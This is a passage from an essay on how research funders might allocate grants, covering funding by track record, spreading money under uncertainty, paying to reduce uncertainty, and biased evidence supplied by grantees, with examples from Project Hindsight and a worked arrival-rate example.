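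Another rule is to fund whoever has the best record. Past success is probably good evidence of skill for individual research groups, but it is less informative for whole types of institution. Isenson's teams found that universities, companies and military laboratories had each produced a share of events within a few percentage points of their share of applied research funding, so none was clearly more efficient. The rule also needs a definition of "best", because A has more credit in total and B has more per dollar.

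Funders who back only established leaders may miss important outsiders. Hindsight describes several scientific contributions by people who the recognised experts thought were wrong. In each case, the successful researcher left the group and found new funding. Isenson took this as a reason to keep several sources of funding for every field.

A third rule is to spread money widely because nobody can settle who deserves the credit. When Congress asked the US National Academy of Sciences how to measure the economic return on research, it got similar advice. According to Social Science Space, the Academy's committee recommended building a world-class community of basic researchers and letting the returns follow.

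Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to divide a small grant. Suppose companies would be equally likely to replace 70% or 95% of B's work. A million dollars for B would then produce either 1.2 or 0.2 units, an average of 0.7, compared with 0.48 from A. Funding B would turn out to be the wrong choice half the time, but giving some of the money to A would lower the average. Dividing the money makes more sense for large grants, because returns diminish, and for trying out groups whose abilities nobody knows yet.

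The funder could also pay to reduce the uncertainty. If it learned the true figure first, it would choose B in one case and A in the other, for an average of 0.84 units. It could spend up to about a sixth of the million dollars on this and still do better than by guessing. For a large programme, a sixth of the budget would easily cover interviews with company engineers and a search through old research plans.

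On balance, the first rule is the best place to start because it relies on the evidence funders can check most easily. A record of past work is more useful for choosing between groups once the funder has settled on a topic. It also makes sense to set aside some money for people the leading researchers would reject, and to let someone else choose them.

### When grantees supply the evidence

Most of what a funder knows about a group's importance comes from the group itself. People overestimate their own contributions even when they have nothing to gain, and grant applicants also have salaries at stake. The funder's staff have a similar interest, since they would like to believe they chose well.

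Project Hindsight had this problem too. Pilot studies suggested that outside contractors would struggle to get information from laboratories with secrets to protect, so the Defense Department mostly used its own staff, who had better access but were judging their own employer. The NSF likewise paid for a study that supported the kind of research it funds. Each agency may have been honest and still have chosen the inventions and dates that suited it.

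Rewarding groups for being irreplaceable could also encourage them to undermine their rivals. Suppose group A in the arrival-rate example persuades funders that C's work is redundant, and C closes. The combined rate of A's rivals falls from 0.5 to 0.3 a year, so A's apparent contribution if it comes first grows from 2 years to 3.3. But the expected wait for the safeguard also rises, from 12 months to 15. A funder who looked only at A's but-for effect would reward A for delaying the safeguard.

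A funder can check some claims by asking people who gain nothing from the answer. Engineers who installed a safeguard can say what they would have used instead, and each group can describe its rivals' progress as well as its own. The best evidence on funging may come from applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Two years later, the funder could ask them whether they did the project anyway and who paid for it.
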